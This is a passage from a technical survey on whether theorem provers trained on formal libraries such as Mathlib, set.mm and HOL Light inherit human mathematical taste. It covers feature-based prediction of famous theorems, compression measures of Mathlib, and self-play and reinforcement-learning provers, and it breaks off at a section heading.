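Different groups applied the three labels for different purposes, so they might have been looking for different things. To find out, Gangloff fitted one set of shared weights to all three labels, plus a correction for each label that the fit kept as small as the data allowed. The shared weights alone scored 0.758 on marked theorems, where the corrected weights scored 0.783. Since 0.5 is chance, the share of the signal that remains is

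$$\frac{0.758 - 0.5}{0.783 - 0.5} \approx 91\%.$$

The same calculation gives 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named ones. The shared weights raise a theorem's score when its proof is long relative to its statement, depends on a long chain of earlier results and draws on several subfields.

Fitting separate weights for each subfield made the predictions slightly worse, by 0.019 on marked theorems, so this test gave no evidence that algebraists and probabilists, for example, look for different things in a theorem. But each subfield has fewer examples to learn from, so the test could have missed small differences in taste.

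Individual mathematicians differ in which structural features they favour. Gangloff took 500 prolific authors on the preprint server arXiv and treated the results stated in their introductions as their selections. For each author, Gangloff estimated the departure from the common weights twice, on separate halves of the author's papers. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.15 to 0.27, depending on the settings, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same field. The most stable difference was in how strongly an author favours results that depend on a long chain of others. Allowing for personal taste improved prediction only slightly, raising the AUROC by 0.008.

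### Transfer to set.mm and HOL Light

Weights that only described the habits of Mathlib's contributors should fail on libraries written by other people. Gangloff applied the weights, without refitting, to set.mm and HOL Light's library, using the five features that all three libraries share: statement length, number of hypotheses, ratio of proof to statement, dependency height and spread over subfields. Renaming would not change any of these features if the division into sections or folders stayed, so this also comes closest to a test on sanitized libraries.

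| Library and label | Positive examples | Mathlib's weights | The library's own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| set.mm, 100 famous theorems | 74 | 0.769 | 0.778 |
| set.mm, named after a person | 138 | 0.672 | 0.654 |
| set.mm, other names | 1,317 | 0.416 | 0.583 |
| HOL Light, 100 famous theorems | 27 | 0.686 | 0.739 |
| HOL Light, named after a person | 55 | 0.749 | 0.715 |
| HOL Light, other names | 90 | 0.536 | 0.741 |

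Weights learned from Mathlib predict which set.mm theorems are famous almost as well as weights fitted to set.mm itself. Someone with one documented library could therefore make a decent guess at the famous theorems in an undocumented one. The HOL Light results point in the same direction but are based on only 27 theorems.

The transfer fails on theorems whose names don't refer to a person. In set.mm the score of 0.416 is worse than chance, so Mathlib's weights tend to rank these theorems below unnamed ones. Most of the named theorems here are elementary laws, such as the commutative law, with short proofs near the bottom of the graph. People evidently name theorems for more than one reason, and the shared weights capture the reason that applies to Sylow's theorems.

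It's less clear that this reason is specific to people. Anyone working towards any goal will tend to reach it after a long chain of preparations. The theorems people single out are also harder to prove. With 32 attempts at each theorem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 8.2% of them, 17.5% of comparable theorems without a label, and 38.1% of theorems chosen at random. A library by a non-human author with its own projects might show the same contrast between results and preparations. Gangloff studied only people's selections, so agreement among them can't rule this out.

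### Definitions and close variants

Mathlib's documentation also lists 2,735 of 43,306 definitions as main definitions. The features available when somebody writes a definition predict this label with an AUROC of only 0.609, while later usage reaches 0.677. Weights fitted to theorems do barely better than chance here, at 0.522. Gangloff also could not predict from a definition's form how much people would use it. Once the model included how often a definition appeared in July 2024, the other features did not improve its predictions of later use. People seem to value a definition for what it lets them do, which shows in later declarations.

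In a second test, Gangloff used the features to try to pick out the human version of a theorem from a group of variants. A language model wrote special cases, weaker versions, generalizations and trivial changes for each of 1,467 theorems that people had singled out. A special case of the theorem on even numbers would be that `a + a` is even whenever `a` is. Gangloff kept only the variants that a prover could prove. Using the features picked out the human version in 33% of groups, against 21% by chance.

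Even that small gain seems to come from how the language model writes variants, rather than from any general reason why people prefer one form to another. When Gangloff left one type of variant out of the fitting and also removed the counts of arguments, the weights did barely better than chance on weaker versions and generalizations. On special cases, they picked the human theorem in only 16% of pairs.

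The result changes if the language model that measures surprise is also given the part of the file before the theorem. It then ranks the human version first in 55% of groups. Gangloff treats this as a leak, because people wrote the earlier text with the theorem in mind, and a program exploring new mathematics would have no such text. But a reader of a finished library does have it, and its declarations help to show which version of the theorem the author wanted. Renaming leaves those declarations in place. It is unknown how much of the 55% would remain without their names and comments.

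### Would a prover acquire the preference?

Gangloff's results show that structure correlates with which theorems people single out, but a prover trained on the same structure would not necessarily come to prefer those theorems. Gangloff's model learned from thousands of labels, which a sanitized library lacks. Training usually rewards a prover for finding proofs, and the reward is the same for a minor lemma as for a landmark theorem. Such a prover may well represent dependency height because it helps to know how hard a goal is, but not use it to choose between goals.

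By contrast, a system that learns to write statements can acquire some of people's habits of selection, because it is trained to imitate their choices of what to state. *Lemmanaid* (2025) trains a language model to produce the shapes of lemmas and uses a symbolic program to fill in the details. It rediscovered between 29% and 39.5% of the human-written lemmas in its Isabelle tests. In *REFACTOR*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a network on the lemmas of set.mm, and it recovered 19.6% of those they had held back.

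A model that learns human habits by imitation can lose them with further training. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, made two copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a conjecturer to propose theorems in Lean and a prover to prove them. The conjecturer started from human problems that the prover hadn't solved. In one run it was rewarded only for theorems that the prover could prove, but not too easily. After about four million proof attempts, it had begun to drift towards long statements that join many alternatives with "or". Such statements eventually made up over 80% of its output, compared with under 10% of the human problems, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, describe the same tendency towards artificially complex theorems and propose rewarding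 diversity to counter it.

In their main run, Bailey and colleagues added a third copy of the model, which scored each proposed theorem for relevance to an unsolved problem and for clarity. With that score in the reward, the statements stayed about as short as the human ones. The same model could recognise clean statements when asked, but stopped producing them when it wasn't rewarded for them. Some of that ability to recognise them came from Bailey and colleagues, who wrote the scoring instructions after studying bad examples. All three copies had also learned from ordinary human text, so we can't tell from this experiment what a prover would learn from a renamed library alone.

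A model might also acquire a preference that resembles the human one without matching it. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, asked people and language models to rate competition problems for interest and difficulty. The models' average interest ratings agreed fairly well with people's. But difficulty accounted for about 47% of the variation in interest for a typical person, and for 90% or more for models trained to reason at length. A prover trained on a renamed library could easily learn which theorems are hard. Because the theorems people single out are harder than average, it would then score above chance on Gangloff's labels, but it might still fail to single out the commutative law, which is easy to prove.

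## Layers of definitions and the compression of Mathlib

The best single predictor Gangloff found of which theorems people single out was dependency height, the length of the chain of earlier results below a theorem. Such chains also keep a library short, because each layer can refer to earlier results by name instead of repeating their contents. In *Compression Is All You Need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue that human mathematics, the tiny part of formal mathematics that people discover and value, is the part that nested definitions, lemmas and theorems can compress. By contrast, formal mathematics includes everything that follows from the axioms. If they are right, a sanitized library still carries a measurable sign of its human authors, because renaming doesn't affect its layers.

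### Decimal notation and the expansion function

The simplest example of such compression is decimal notation. Writing five thousand with only the symbol 1 takes five thousand symbols. Aksenov and colleagues use the word "macro" for a new symbol that stands for a longer string. With macros for 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, five thousand takes five symbols, and 4,728 takes 4 + 7 + 2 + 8 = 21.

Their expansion function measures what a set of macros achieves. For whole numbers it is

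$$f(s) = \max\{r : s \text{ symbols are enough for every number up to } r\}.$$

Without macros, $f(s) = s$. With the powers of ten as macros, $f(9) = 18$, because 19 is the first number that needs ten symbols. Similarly, $f(18) = 198$ and $f(27) = 1{,}998$, so every nine extra symbols increase $f(s)$ about tenfold. The powers of any other base $b$ also give exponential growth, of about $b^{s/(b-1)}$.

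A larger set of macros can reach larger numbers with the same number of symbols, but it is harder to remember. Every whole number is a sum of at most four squares, so with a macro for each square, four symbols are enough to write any whole number. But there are a thousand squares up to a million, and only six powers of ten above 1. Aksenov and colleagues are interested in sets that are small enough to remember and still give exponential growth.

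Whole numbers are the simplest case of a free abelian monoid. In general, such a monoid has several basic symbols, and an element is determined by how many copies of each symbol it contains, regardless of order. The results for whole numbers carry over to all free abelian monoids. In a free monoid, the elements are strings, so *ab* and *ba* are different. A free monoid seems to be the better model of a formal proof, since a formal proof is a string of symbols.

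Macros help far less with strings. Aksenov and colleagues prove that if the number of macros of each length grows no faster than some power of the length, then $f(s)$ is smaller than $d \cdot s$ for some constant $d$. For an alphabet of two letters and one macro of each length, their condition gives $d = 9$, so no choice of macros can extend the reach even ninefold. They prove this by counting. There are $2^{100}$ strings of 100 letters, and too few combinations of a few macros to cover them all.

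They also show that a much larger set of macros can exceed this limit, with a reach of at least $e^{c\sqrt{s}}$ for some constant $c$. They choose the set mostly at random, and for a length of 100 letters it would have more than $10^{29}$ macros.

How fast the number of elements grows with length matters more here than whether the monoid is abelian or free. The number grows polynomially in a free abelian monoid and exponentially in a free monoid. Aksenov and colleagues get the same exponential gain from few macros in free nilpotent monoids, where the order of multiplication matters to a limited extent and growth is still slow.

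### Three measurements on a toy library

To compare Mathlib with these models, Aksenov and colleagues measure three quantities for each of its elements. The wrapped length is the number of tokens, such as names, brackets and keywords, in its Lean source. The unwrapped length is the number of primitives that remain after expanding every reference, where the primitives are the items in Lean's own core library. The depth is the length of the longest chain of references down to a primitive. A library of four declarations is enough to show how they work:

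```lean
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := Nat.add n n
def times4 (n : Nat) : Nat := double (double n)
def times16 (n : Nat) : Nat := times4 (times4 n)
def times256 (n : Nat) : Nat := times16 (times16 n)
```

If an element $u$ refers $w_i$ times to the element $v_i$, its unwrapped length is

$$|u| = \sum_i w_i\,|v_i|,$$

and each primitive has length 1. Here `Nat` and `Nat.add` are primitives. Each declaration refers to `Nat` three times, because Lean's internal version repeats the type of `n` in the body.

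| Declaration | Wrapped length | Unwrapped length | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| `double` | 13 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 |
| `times4` | 15 | 3 + 2 × 4 = 11 | 2 |
| `times16` | 15 | 3 + 2 × 11 = 25 | 3 |
| `times256` | 15 | 3 + 2 × 25 = 53 | 4 |

The source lines stay the same length from level to level, while the unwrapped length somewhat more than doubles. The base-2 logarithm of the unwrapped length therefore grows by slightly more than one bit per level.

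### The measurements on Mathlib

Aksenov and colleagues analysed a copy of Mathlib from October 2025 with 463,719 elements, or 463,661 after merging the few that refer to each other in a circle. Depth reaches about 300, and the median unwrapped length grows by about one bit per level, as in the toy library. The median wrapped length stays between roughly 50 and 120 tokens at almost every depth, so people don't write longer entries as they move further from the axioms.

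The longest element is a theorem of algebraic geometry, with an unwrapped length of about $10^{104}$. Aksenov and colleagues obtained this length by adding up lengths level by level, as in the table above. Nobody could print the expanded version, since the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. The theorem's source is about 600 lines long, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026).

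The models predict different patterns for the macros themselves:

| Model | Logarithm of unwrapped length, as depth grows | Wrapped length, as depth grows |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, powers of a base | Linear | Flat |
| Numbers, squares or other fixed powers | Roughly linear | Flat |
| Numbers, much sparser macros ($b^{b^j}$) | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
| Strings, few macros | Hardly any depth beyond 1 | Hardly any depth beyond 1 |
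| Strings, random macros | Linear | Quadratic |
| Mathlib, as measured | Roughly linear | Roughly flat |

Mathlib matches the first two rows. Aksenov and colleagues prefer the powers-of-a-base model because it needs far fewer macros. They infer that human mathematics grows like a free abelian monoid inside formal mathematics that grows exponentially.

Mathlib does not match the model perfectly. In the model, each power of ten is written as ten copies of the one before, so all macros have the same wrapped length, and wrapped length can't predict unwrapped length. In Mathlib it can, and each extra token of wrapped length goes with an unwrapped length about 1.3 times as long (0.4 bits). Aksenov and colleagues suggest that Mathlib mixes macros with ordinary elements, which are more like 4,728 than 1,000 and take longer to write as they get larger.

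They also concede that depth in Mathlib reflects its authors' choices, whereas in the model it comes from the shortest way to write each element. For example, `times256` could apply `double` eight times directly, which would reduce its depth from 4 to 2 but take 33 tokens instead of 15. Depth also depends on which elements the analysis counts as macros, because leaving some out shortens the chains of references.

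Aksenov and colleagues found little compression when they counted only definition-like elements as macros. Most of the compression therefore seems to come from lemmas and theorems, which can be used without repeating their proofs, so the layers are mostly not layers of definitions. Intermediate claims within a single proof also shorten it. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that some Mathlib proofs would be $2^{300}$ to $2^{450}$ times as long without them.

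Aksenov and colleagues also don't know which elements of Mathlib correspond to the powers of ten. Many elements are abbreviations or trivial special cases that no one would need to remember. Filters are a better candidate because they let one definition of a limit replace many. The authors consider finding the right set a central open problem, and without it the comparison between Mathlib and the monoids remains loose.

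Part of the compression comes from Lean's automation rather than from mathematical concepts. Wrapped length counts source tokens, while unwrapped length also includes the many references that Lean inserts automatically. An automatic tactic such as `simp` is one token however many lemmas it applies. Aksenov and colleagues chose to count tokens because counting references made elements that rely on automation look long without being deep. But counting tokens makes the effect of automation look like compression by definitions and lemmas.

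The most serious problem for the thesis is that the toy library fits the same pattern. A program could extend it indefinitely with functions that multiply by ever larger numbers. Each would be as easy to write as the last, the unwrapped length would grow by about a bit per level, and few people would want to read the result. The measurements show that Mathlib consists of short entries that reuse earlier ones. Showing that this is typical of human mathematics in particular would require the same measurements on a library whose contents people had not selected, and Aksenov and colleagues measured only Mathlib.

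They expect a difference for a theoretical reason. Some logical formulas are false for every way of assigning true or false to their variables. For typical formulas of this kind, the shortest proofs of this fact are believed to be exponentially long, because there is essentially nothing to do but check every assignment. A formula with 100 variables has more than $10^{30}$ assignments, and no choice of definitions is expected to help much. If this is right, formal mathematics contains vast regions that cannot be compressed much. But it also contains regions that compress well and interest nobody, so compressibility might be necessary but not sufficient for human mathematics.

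### Taste and interest as ratios of lengths

Aksenov and colleagues propose to use compression to guide programs that explore mathematics. They define two scores for an element $u$, which they label "taste" and "interest":

$$T_0(u) = \frac{\text{unwrapped length of } u}{\text{wrapped length of } u}, \qquad I_0(u) = \frac{\text{tokens in the proof of } u}{\text{tokens in the statement of } u}.$$

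The first measures reductive compression, or how much the earlier library shortens $u$. In the toy library it rises from 4/13 ≈ 0.3 for `double` to 53/15 ≈ 3.5 for `times256`. The second measures deductive compression, or how long a proof is relative to its statement. The Lean theorem on sums of even numbers has 27 tokens in its statement and 33 in its proof, so its $I_0$ is about 1.2.

In Mathlib, $T_0$ largely measures depth. Typical wrapped lengths differ by a factor of two or three, whereas unwrapped lengths range up to $10^{104}$, so the unwrapped length almost completely determines the ranking. A trivial fact can therefore have a huge score. Mathlib's theorem that zero is an infinitesimal number takes 8 tokens but expands to $3.6 \times 10^{31}$ primitives, because its one-line proof mentions the hyperreal numbers, whose construction is long.

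Nobody had compared these measures with human judgments when Aksenov and colleagues proposed them. Gangloff has since tested measures similar to both. Unfolded size, the size of a theorem after everything below it is unfolded, ranks marked, listed and named theorems above others with AUROCs of 0.723, 0.711 and 0.718, well above chance but below the scores of the full set of features. Unfolded size and dependency height rank theorems almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, and in a model that included height, unfolded size had no clear weight of its own. The ratio of proof length to statement length, which resembles $I_0$, did slightly worse than either.

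$I_0$ sometimes fails because a routine computation can have a short statement and a long proof, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines, as Gangloff points out. A clumsy proof also raises the score. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) reports that AI-written Lean libraries have much longer proofs than human-written ones but only somewhat longer statements, so $I_0$ would tend to rate the AI-written theorems as more interesting.

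Aksenov and colleagues give a counterexample in which the proof is long for a better reason. A $k$-consistency statement asserts that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than $k$ symbols. Such a statement is short whenever $k$ has a short description. But the logician Pavel Pudlák showed that in a sufficiently strong consistent system, every proof of it has length at least on the order of $\sqrt{k}$, whatever definitions one adds. For $k = 10^{12}$, that means a proof of around a million symbols for a statement of a line or two. Describing $k$ with the Busy Beaver function, which eventually outgrows every function a program can compute, makes the score vastly larger still. These theorems belong to endless families of similar ones, so a program rewarded for $I_0$ might produce little else, even though few people would want to see more than one from each family.

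To avoid this, they suggest a score modelled on PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. A hypothetical reader usually moves from an element to something it refers to, but occasionally jumps to a random element, with a preference for those with high $T_0$ or $I_0$. An element's score is the share of time the reader spends there. This favours elements that support other high-scoring ones, which a $k$-consistency statement rarely does. But following references leads towards basic facts about equality and types, and Li and colleagues found that centrality in Mathlib's graph reflects the infrastructure of the language more than mathematical relevance. The scores would depend heavily on how often the reader jumps, which Aksenov and colleagues left open.

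Barkeshli and colleagues define the efficiency of a theorem as the complexity of its simplest proof divided by the length of its statement. Because they use the simplest proof that exists, not the one somebody happened to write, a clumsy proof no longer raises the score. No program can compute this efficiency in general, only relative to a limited body of mathematics, and the score then depends on what that body contains.

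Bengio and Malkin (2024), in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, use compression to define which theorems are useful. A theorem is useful if adding it to a library makes the library a better summary of all provable statements. A good library has a short description and lets one derive many further statements in a few steps. Joining a hundred theorems with "and" gains nothing, because the combined theorem takes about as long to write as the hundred separate ones. An ugly variant of a theorem also gains nothing, unless it is shorter or helps to prove more. The criterion needs no human ratings, although Bengio and Malkin think that starting from human theorems would make learning more efficient.

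Computing it exactly would take far too much computation, so Bengio and Whitammer suggest looking at how often other proofs use a theorem. Gangloff included a similar measure, the amount of text a library saves by proving a result once. If five proofs use a lemma whose proof has 40 symbols and whose statement has 20, stating it separately saves 4 × 40 − 20 = 140 symbols. This was one of the usage features that added almost nothing when predicting which theorems people single out. Saving text seems to explain why a lemma is worth having better than it explains why a theorem is famous.

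### Would any prover with limited memory build layers?

Aksenov and colleagues write that compressible mathematics suits human minds and human laziness. However, with numbers as large as those they report, almost any author would have to work in layers. Barkeshli and colleagues, whose paper shares one author with theirs, write that even AI agents a billion times faster than people would have to follow compressible paths, because they could not take a googol steps ($10^{100}$) either. Dividing $10^{104}$ by a billion still leaves $10^{95}$.

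The layers also give any prover more possible moves to search through. If a prover has $b$ possible moves at each step and the shortest proof takes $D$ steps, a simple search takes about $b^D$ attempts. With 10 moves and 12 steps, that is $10^{12}$. If some new lemmas halve the length of the proof but double the number of possible moves, the search takes $20^6$, or 64 million, attempts. But if the prover keeps so many lemmas that it has 1,000 possible moves, the same six steps take $10^{18}$ attempts, which is more than it would need without any of the new lemmas. A prover therefore needs a small set of useful lemmas, whether or not it shares any human interests.

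Barkeshli and colleagues expect different reasoners to find different small sets of abstractions useful. Proof assistants already need definitions and proofs of facts that people find too trivial to mention, while a superhuman mathematician might need only two pages to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. For example, writing numbers up to a million with powers of ten takes 6 macros and at most 54 symbols per number, while powers of two take 19 macros and at most 19 symbols. Both give exponential growth, so the theorem doesn't explain why people settled on base ten.

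Human limits may show most clearly in the size of each layer. Bengio and Whitammer suggest that people's small working memory may push human thought towards abstractions, and that it would be worth testing whether a similar limit helps machines. A prover without such a limit could write entries of several thousand tokens and use fewer layers, much as the longer version of `times256` has half the depth. So the typical Mathlib entry length of 50 to 120 tokens may be more characteristic of people than the exponential growth is, though Lean's tooling and Mathlib's style rules could also influence that length.

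Subject matter also affects how well mathematics compresses. Barkeshli and colleagues observe that algebra papers often need only ten pages, whereas the geometer Clifford Taubes can hardly write a paper in fewer than a hundred. They think it is harder to build a self-contained structure of reusable lemmas in analysis. Since humans write the papers in both fields, such differences probably come from the mathematics itself or from each field's traditions.

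Barkeshli and colleagues leave open whether a theorem is important because it stands out within all of provable mathematics, because it stands out only among known results, or because people value it for social or historical reasons. They propose having AI systems explore a short distance beyond known human mathematics and measuring how well the results compress, which would provide the comparison that the Mathlib measurements lack. If this nearby mathematics compresses just as well, something other than compression must have guided people's choices. They also consider the possibility that mathematics is more like art or engineering, in which case an AI system would have to understand people before it could find the mathematics they value.

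Expanding everything in a library to primitives would remove the human layers, but by these measurements no computer could write out the result. Someone who wants to remove human structure could instead replace those layers with others. Aksenov and colleagues suggest a suitable problem for a program, which is to find the set of macros that makes the library shortest, given a dependency graph and a fixed number of macros. A program that solved it would choose layers by length alone, but its input would still be the graph people built and the theorems they chose to prove.

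## Library order and theorem lists as a curriculum

The people who chose which theorems to prove also had to put them in order. A proof can only use what comes before it, but people choose the rest of the order, and a program that trains on the library inherits their choices. Those choices might act as a curriculum, like a textbook that puts easy exercises before hard ones. To find out, we need to know how much of the order is a choice, and then whether a learner does better with it than without it.

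### Counting the valid orders

Suppose a small library has five declarations:

| Label | Declaration | Must come after |
|---|---|---|
| a | Definition of an even number | – |
| b | Distributive law | – |
| c | The sum of two even numbers is even | a and b |
| d | Definition of the reverse of a list | – |
| e | The reverse of the empty list is empty | d |

Suppose a library has five items, a to e, where c depends on a and b, and e depends on d. Five items have 120 possible orders. In a third of them c comes after both a and b, and in half of those e also comes after d, which leaves 20 valid orders. Someone who has the dependency graph therefore needs at most $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits to learn which order the library uses. Without the graph they would need up to $\log_2 120 \approx 6.9$ bits, so the dependencies account for the other 2.6 bits.

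The 4.3 bits are an upper limit because authors' habits make some orders more likely than others. Most people would group the facts about even numbers together and the facts about lists together. Only four of the 20 orders do that: abcde, bacde, deabc and debac. A reader who expects this grouping learns at most two bits from the order. If the reader didn't expect it, the grouping is evidence of the authors' habits, since an order picked at random from the 20 would keep the subjects together only one time in five.

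The dependency graph is partly a human product. If somebody found a proof of c that didn't use the distributive law, b could go anywhere, and the number of valid orders would rise from 20 to 30. Many of Mathlib's arrows come from proofs alone, so different proofs would permit different orders of the same theorems.

Li and colleagues found 119,633 declarations in Mathlib that no other declaration uses. All of them could go at the end of the library in any order, and specifying that order alone would take about 1.8 million bits. Very little of that information can reflect taste, because people rarely care which of two neighbouring lemmas comes first. Mathlib is also only partly ordered. People order the declarations within a file and state which other files it imports, but they leave the order of unrelated files open. The division into files is a more promising place to look for human choices.

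### Files, names and dependencies

The agreement of 0.71 between Mathlib's files and name prefixes, and of only 0.34 between the prefixes and the dependency clusters, comes from a score that measures how much one grouping of the declarations reveals about another. Let $H(A)$ be the average number of bits it takes to specify a declaration's group in a grouping $A$, calculated in the same way as Gangloff's measure of spread over subfields. Let $I(A;B)$ be the number of those bits that knowing a declaration's group in $B$ would save. The score is

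$$\text{NMI}(A,B) = \frac{2\,I(A;B)}{H(A)+H(B)}.$$

For example, suppose four declarations are split evenly between two name prefixes and between two files. If the declarations in each file share a prefix, the score is 1. If each file holds one declaration of each prefix, knowing the file doesn't help to guess the prefix, and the score is 0.

Li and colleagues conclude that people's groupings of the library by file and by name agree with each other far more than either agrees with its logic. This is plausible, since the same contributor often picks both the name and the file. But the gap between the two scores, 0.71 and 0.34, is hard to interpret, because the score tends to be higher when groups are small. If each of the four declarations above had its own file, the score would be 2/3 no matter how the prefixes paired them. The 0.71 compares 2,241 prefixes with 6,993 files, and half of those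 prefixes occur in only one file, while the 0.34 involves just 22 clusters. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) shows that biases in this score can change which clustering algorithm looks best. A comparison between two coarse groupings is safer. Mathlib's top-level folders and the clusters in its import graph scored 0.42, so even the imports that people write by hand follow their folders only loosely.

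The dependencies between declarations are enough to separate the main branches of mathematics, even without names or file boundaries. The clustering algorithm received only those dependencies and grouped declarations that are linked more densely than chance would predict. Seven of its 22 clusters hold 99.1% of the declarations. They correspond roughly to sets and order, category theory, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, analysis with probability, and mathematical logic. Of the declarations whose prefix is `CategoryTheory`, 97.4% landed in the same cluster.

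A file's boundary can show what its author regarded as a single topic when the arrows don't, and renaming doesn't change that boundary. On average, only 10.7% of the arrows that touch a file have both ends inside it. In 584 files, no declaration uses any other from the same file. According to Li and colleagues, most of these 584 files are collections of lemmas gathered under one topic so that others could find them.

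Imports reflect tooling more than taste, because Lean can only import whole files. One file on ordered algebra imports a file of about 50 declarations and uses two of them, or 4%. The median for Mathlib is 1.6%. By the same count, files have 66 declarations on average, so a typical import supplies about one declaration that the importing file uses. In 37% of cases, the import supplies none and only makes other files available. Chains of imports like these account for 92% of the dependencies between files. A program that used the import list to find what a theorem needs would mostly find material the theorem doesn't use.

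Lean inserts 74.2% of the arrows automatically, and these restrict the order as firmly as any other arrow. A proof that $a + 0 = a$ may name one earlier lemma, but Lean adds references to the declarations that give meaning to + and 0, and those must come first. So some of the ordering that looks logically necessary in the graph comes from Lean's design, and the same theorems in another proof assistant would have a different set of valid orders.

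### What is on the list

The list of theorems is a larger human contribution than their order, although people did not choose every theorem on it. Lean generates copies about addition from declarations that contributors mark with `to_additive`. The marked declarations and their copies together make up about 11.6% of Mathlib.

In the graph, 44.8% of theorems are not used anywhere else in Mathlib. Some are generated copies, some serve projects outside Mathlib, and others are presumably there because people wanted them.

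Authors also indicate which results they consider important by choosing between the keywords `theorem` and `lemma`, which Lean treats identically. Renaming would not remove this information. Results that people labelled as theorems have on average 1.47 times as many uses as those they labelled as lemmas. The labels are noisy, since more than a third of the labelled theorems have no uses, but a careful sanitizer would still replace every `lemma` with `theorem`.

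The list's most useful property for a learner may be that so much of it is easy. Among Mathlib's tactic proofs, 39% have a single step and 69% have at most three. Such a list could work as a curriculum in any order, because a learner at almost any level would find some theorems just within reach.

### Keeping HOL Light's theorems and discarding the proofs

One way to measure how useful the theorem list is would be to train a prover with the list and nothing else. Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues (2019) went part of the way in *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation*. They trained a prover, DeepHOL Zero, on theorems from HOL Light's library without the human proofs, using the benchmark that Bansal, Loos and colleagues (2019) had built from that library in *HOList*. They trained it on 10,214 theorems, then measured how many of 3,225 others it could prove. For each theorem, it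 could use any definition or theorem that came earlier in the benchmark, which gave it about 10,000 candidates at a typical step.

The prover learned from the proofs it found. A neural network ranked the available tactics and the earlier theorems to use with them, and the prover searched for a proof by following the highest-ranked options. Whenever it found one, a program removed each earlier theorem that made no difference to the step that used it, and the network trained on what remained. The prover then tried again with the improved network.

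At first this failed. An untrained network rarely picked a helpful theorem from 10,000, so the prover found few proofs, had little to learn from, and got stuck at 7.0%. The remedy was to choose at least half of the suggested theorems by a fixed formula that looks for symbols in common with the goal. If a symbol $i$ occurs in $n_i$ of the library's $N$ theorems, its weight is $w_i = \log(N/n_i)$, so rare symbols count for more. The similarity of a goal $G$ and an earlier theorem $P$ is then

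$$s(G,P) = \frac{\sum_{i \in G \cap P} w_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in G} w_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i \in P} w_i^2}}.$$

For a goal about orthogonal matrices, for example, the library's other theorems about orthogonal matrices rank higher because the symbol for "orthogonal" is rare. The common tactics can still work when a few of the suggested theorems are irrelevant. With eight random extras, the tactic MESON still succeeded 87% of the time on steps from human proofs, but with 32 it succeeded only 6% of the time.

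| Training | Unseen theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Imitating human proofs, without practice | 49.95% |
| Practice alone | 7.0% |
| Practice, with suggestions from the formula | 56.3% |
| Practice, with the formula and human proofs | 59.9% |

The last two rows compare the same system with and without human proofs. With them, it proved 3.6 percentage points more of the 3,225 theorems, or about 116 more. The prover that practised also proved more theorems than the one that only imitated, but that comparison is less even because the practice took more than 25 years of processor time.

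For anyone who wants a prover that has learned as little as possible about people, this is encouraging. Human proofs carry human habits of reasoning, and leaving them out cost this prover little. (They weren't entirely absent. Bansal and colleagues picked one of three versions of the formula by checking which best predicted the theorems used in human proofs.)

The rest of the human structure stayed in place, and the prover relied on it heavily. The formula counts symbols without interpreting them, so it would work equally well if the symbol for "orthogonal" were `d812`. But it works only because somebody defined orthogonal matrices and then stated a number of facts about them. Shared rare symbols would be a much weaker guide in a list of unrelated truths. The formula also can't account for all of the prover's success. When it chose all the earlier theorems and the network learned only to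 pick tactics, the prover solved 43% of the unseen theorems at some point in training, compared with 64% for the full system.

HOL Light's theorem order prevented circular proofs by letting each proof use only what came before it in the library. Unlike a teacher's syllabus, it didn't determine the order in which the prover attempted theorems during training, since up to 2,000 copies of the prover worked on them in parallel.

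The order also preserved some information about the missing proofs. In the five-declaration library, the statement of c mentions even numbers and addition but not the distributive law, so without the proofs, nothing in the statements connects b with c. But b still comes before c because the human proof of c needed it. A prover that may use everything earlier on the list therefore has available whatever the human proof used. Shuffling the list as far as the statements allow could remove this information, but it would require another way to prevent circular proofs and might leave some theorems without the lemmas they need.

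### Learning from a list without an order

A year earlier, Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving*, had trained a prover called rlCoP on Mizar's theorems without showing it any human proofs. Olšák's name-blind network later outperformed rlCoP. Each problem came with its own set of facts, so the prover never had to search a whole library, and it did not use the library's order.

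Before training, rlCoP has almost no strategy. It tries sequences of legal steps and keeps count of how they turn out. From any position it takes the step $i$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{w_i}{n_i} + c\,p_i\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times it has tried the step, $w_i$ is the total reward that followed, $N$ is the number of visits to the position, and $p_i$ is a learned estimate of how promising the step is. The constant $c$ was 2. The first term favours steps that have worked, and the second favours promising steps that the prover has rarely tried. After each round, rlCoP uses its search records to improve its estimates of steps and positions.

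Kaliszyk and colleagues took 32,524 problems and set aside a random tenth for testing. Without learning, rlCoP solved 804 of the 3,252 test problems. One round of learning from its own attempts raised this to 1,354. By the fifth round it solved 1,624, which is 42% more than the 1,143 that the same basic prover solved in the same number of steps with a conventional, hand-designed search.

One reason rlCoP improved when DeepHOL Zero initially stalled is that rlCoP didn't have to pick from 10,000 earlier theorems. Another is that it could solve a quarter of the training problems before it had learned anything, so it started with plenty of successes. Bansal and colleagues have more direct evidence that early successes matter. They used their formula and randomly chosen tactics to prove about 20% of HOL Light's training theorems, then gave those proofs to the version that had stalled. It no longer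 stalled, though it never caught up with the version that used the formula throughout.

A prover can learn from an unordered list of theorems if enough of them are easy. Human libraries are probably well suited to this because people divide hard results into small lemmas. But the Mizar experiment may exaggerate the effect, because it used problems that other automatic provers had already solved, which left out much of the harder material.

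These systems show that a learner doesn't need to follow the library's order, but they don't show whether following it would help. Testing that requires giving the same learner the same material in different orders.

### Two orders for the same projects

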